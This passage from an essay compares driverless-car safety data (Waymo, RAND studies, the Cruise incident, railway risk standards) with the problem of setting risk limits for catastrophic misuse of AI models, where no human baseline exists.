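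The study's benchmark is all drivers, including drunk ones, so it doesn't directly test Britain's standard. If careful drivers had 56% of the average rate of serious crashes, as in the invented example, an 85% reduction against the average would be a 73% reduction against careful drivers. At the bottom of the confidence interval, though, Waymo's rate would be about 10% higher than theirs. Waymo has tried to make this comparison more directly by simulating an attentive, unimpaired driver in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. When responding to somebody else's mistake, the simulated driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This lead is much smaller than the road data suggest, and it comes from few simulations.

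The study covers too few miles to establish whether Waymo prevents deaths. At the American average, human drivers would have caused about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so an equally deadly fleet would have about an even chance of recording none. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. One death would raise that to about 435 million. Waymo's fleet has grown quickly since the study, so it may soon have driven enough miles for such a test, if it hasn't already.

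The counting rule would then matter more, because with so few deaths a single case can change the conclusion. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. This death is included if the count covers every crash involving a Waymo, but not if it covers only crashes where the Waymo was at fault. Either rule is defensible if the human benchmark uses the same one.

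Until there are enough deaths to compare, serious injuries are the best substitute. They would be misleading if driverless cars crashed less often but their crashes were deadlier. The results show no sign of this, but they come mostly from slow city streets and can't be extended to motorways.

### Average, careful or nearly perfect?

If self-driving cars that were only as safe as the average driver replaced every driver in the United States, around 39,000 people would still die each year, and companies would know roughly how many deaths to expect before they sold the cars. Society tolerates that many deaths from human drivers partly because it can't replace them with better ones, but it can demand improvements to software. Careful drivers would also become less safe by switching to a car that drove only as well as the average person.

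The opposite danger is waiting too long. If driverless cars were 10% safer than people and took over a fifth of American driving, they would save about 800 lives a year. Holding them back for a decade until they were nearly perfect would therefore mean about 8,000 more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves, also of RAND, modelled many versions of this choice. Introducing the cars when they were 10% safer almost always saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, and in some scenarios it saved over half a million more over several decades.

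This argument holds only if the cars really are 10% safer, which nobody can know at the start. If they are 10% more dangerous, the same rollout would cause 800 extra deaths a year. Starting with a small fleet is therefore sensible. A fleet twice as deadly as American drivers would cause less than one extra death over the distance covered in Waymo's study, and most of its faults would show up in minor crashes long before then.

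Kalra and Groves's model also rests on the assumption that the public will put up with the early crashes, and people may not if the cars fail in ways that no human driver would. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Nearly any human driver would have got out to look. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned the company, later stopped funding its robotaxis.

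Suppose 100 people die each year, and a system would prevent 90 of those deaths but cause 15 new ones of this kind. The total would fall to 25, which is a strong reason to allow the system. But the 15 victims may be people who would otherwise have lived, such as pedestrians who get nothing from the service. I don't think this justifies blocking the system and letting 75 more people die each year, but it does justify making the company fix the new failures quickly, even when its overall numbers are excellent.

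New failures can also happen at the same time. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, whereas a faulty update could reach every car in a fleet overnight. The average death rate over the previous year would not reveal this risk because, as with expected deaths, a small chance of a very large accident barely affects the average until the accident happens.

### At least as good as what came before

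The European railway standard EN 50126 includes the GAMAB principle (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), which requires a new system's safety to be "globally at least as good" as that of an equivalent existing system. France has a similar requirement for automated road transport.

The word "globally" allows a reduction in one danger to offset an increase in another. A driverless metro may have more accidents at its platform doors than an older line if it avoids enough collisions to compensate. The rule would also accept the imaginary car that replaces 100 deaths with 25, so fairness to the 15 new victims would need a separate rule.

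GAMAB becomes stricter over time, because each safer system sets the standard for its successors. Comparing a new AI model with the latest existing one can instead let the danger of misuse grow a little with every release. This is because a new model that helps attackers adds to the help they already have, whereas a new metro line replaces an existing system.

The same railway standard describes another method, which doesn't require an earlier system for comparison. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 per year among older children and young teenagers. A new system should add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year. This is close to an absolute scale, since the starting figure is unrelated to trains.

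However, a limit on each person's risk is unsafe to use for catastrophes. A technology with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people on Earth would add 1 in 100,000 to each person's yearly risk. It would meet the limit, even though the expected number of deaths would be 80,000 a year. The standard partly addresses this problem by requiring lower rates when many people could die at once.

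### Why there is no human driver to match for catastrophic misuse

The rule for cars, which allows a system once it does no more harm than the people it replaces, can be applied to other AI systems when they really do replace people. If an AI system reads X-rays instead of a radiologist, a hospital can compare how many tumours each misses, much as Waymo compares crashes.

A human baseline fails for crime, even where there are good figures. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024. An AI system that caused the same amount would be no worse than people by this standard, but human criminals would carry on, so total losses would double. Losses should instead be compared with those in a world without the system, and the harm that people already do doesn't justify adding as much again.

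For the worst attacks, there is no known rate to compare with. No terrorist group has ever killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Fifty years without such an attack only rules out, with 95% confidence, a yearly chance above roughly 6%. The true figure could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. A requirement to be "as safe as today" would therefore have no definite baseline, and a model could multiply the risk many times without anyone being able to prove it from the record.

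AI developers also can't start with small harms and learn from them as Waymo did. Waymo learned from thousands of minor collisions, which are common enough to count and are related to the serious ones. Attempted misuse and failed safeguards give AI developers some warning, but nobody knows how many blocked requests correspond to one attack. Unlike road hazards, attackers look for whatever weakness is left after each repair. The benefits of AI are also harder to weigh against its harms. A driverless car that prevents nine deaths and causes one clearly saves lives overall, but a model's medical discoveries and its contribution to a possible epidemic are both uncertain, and may affect different people in different decades.

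For these dangers, a government has to choose a limit on the total risk, as the Health and Safety Executive did for industrial sites. SB 53 uses almost the same number of deaths as the British limit, but has no equivalent of that limit's annual probability of 1 in 5,000.
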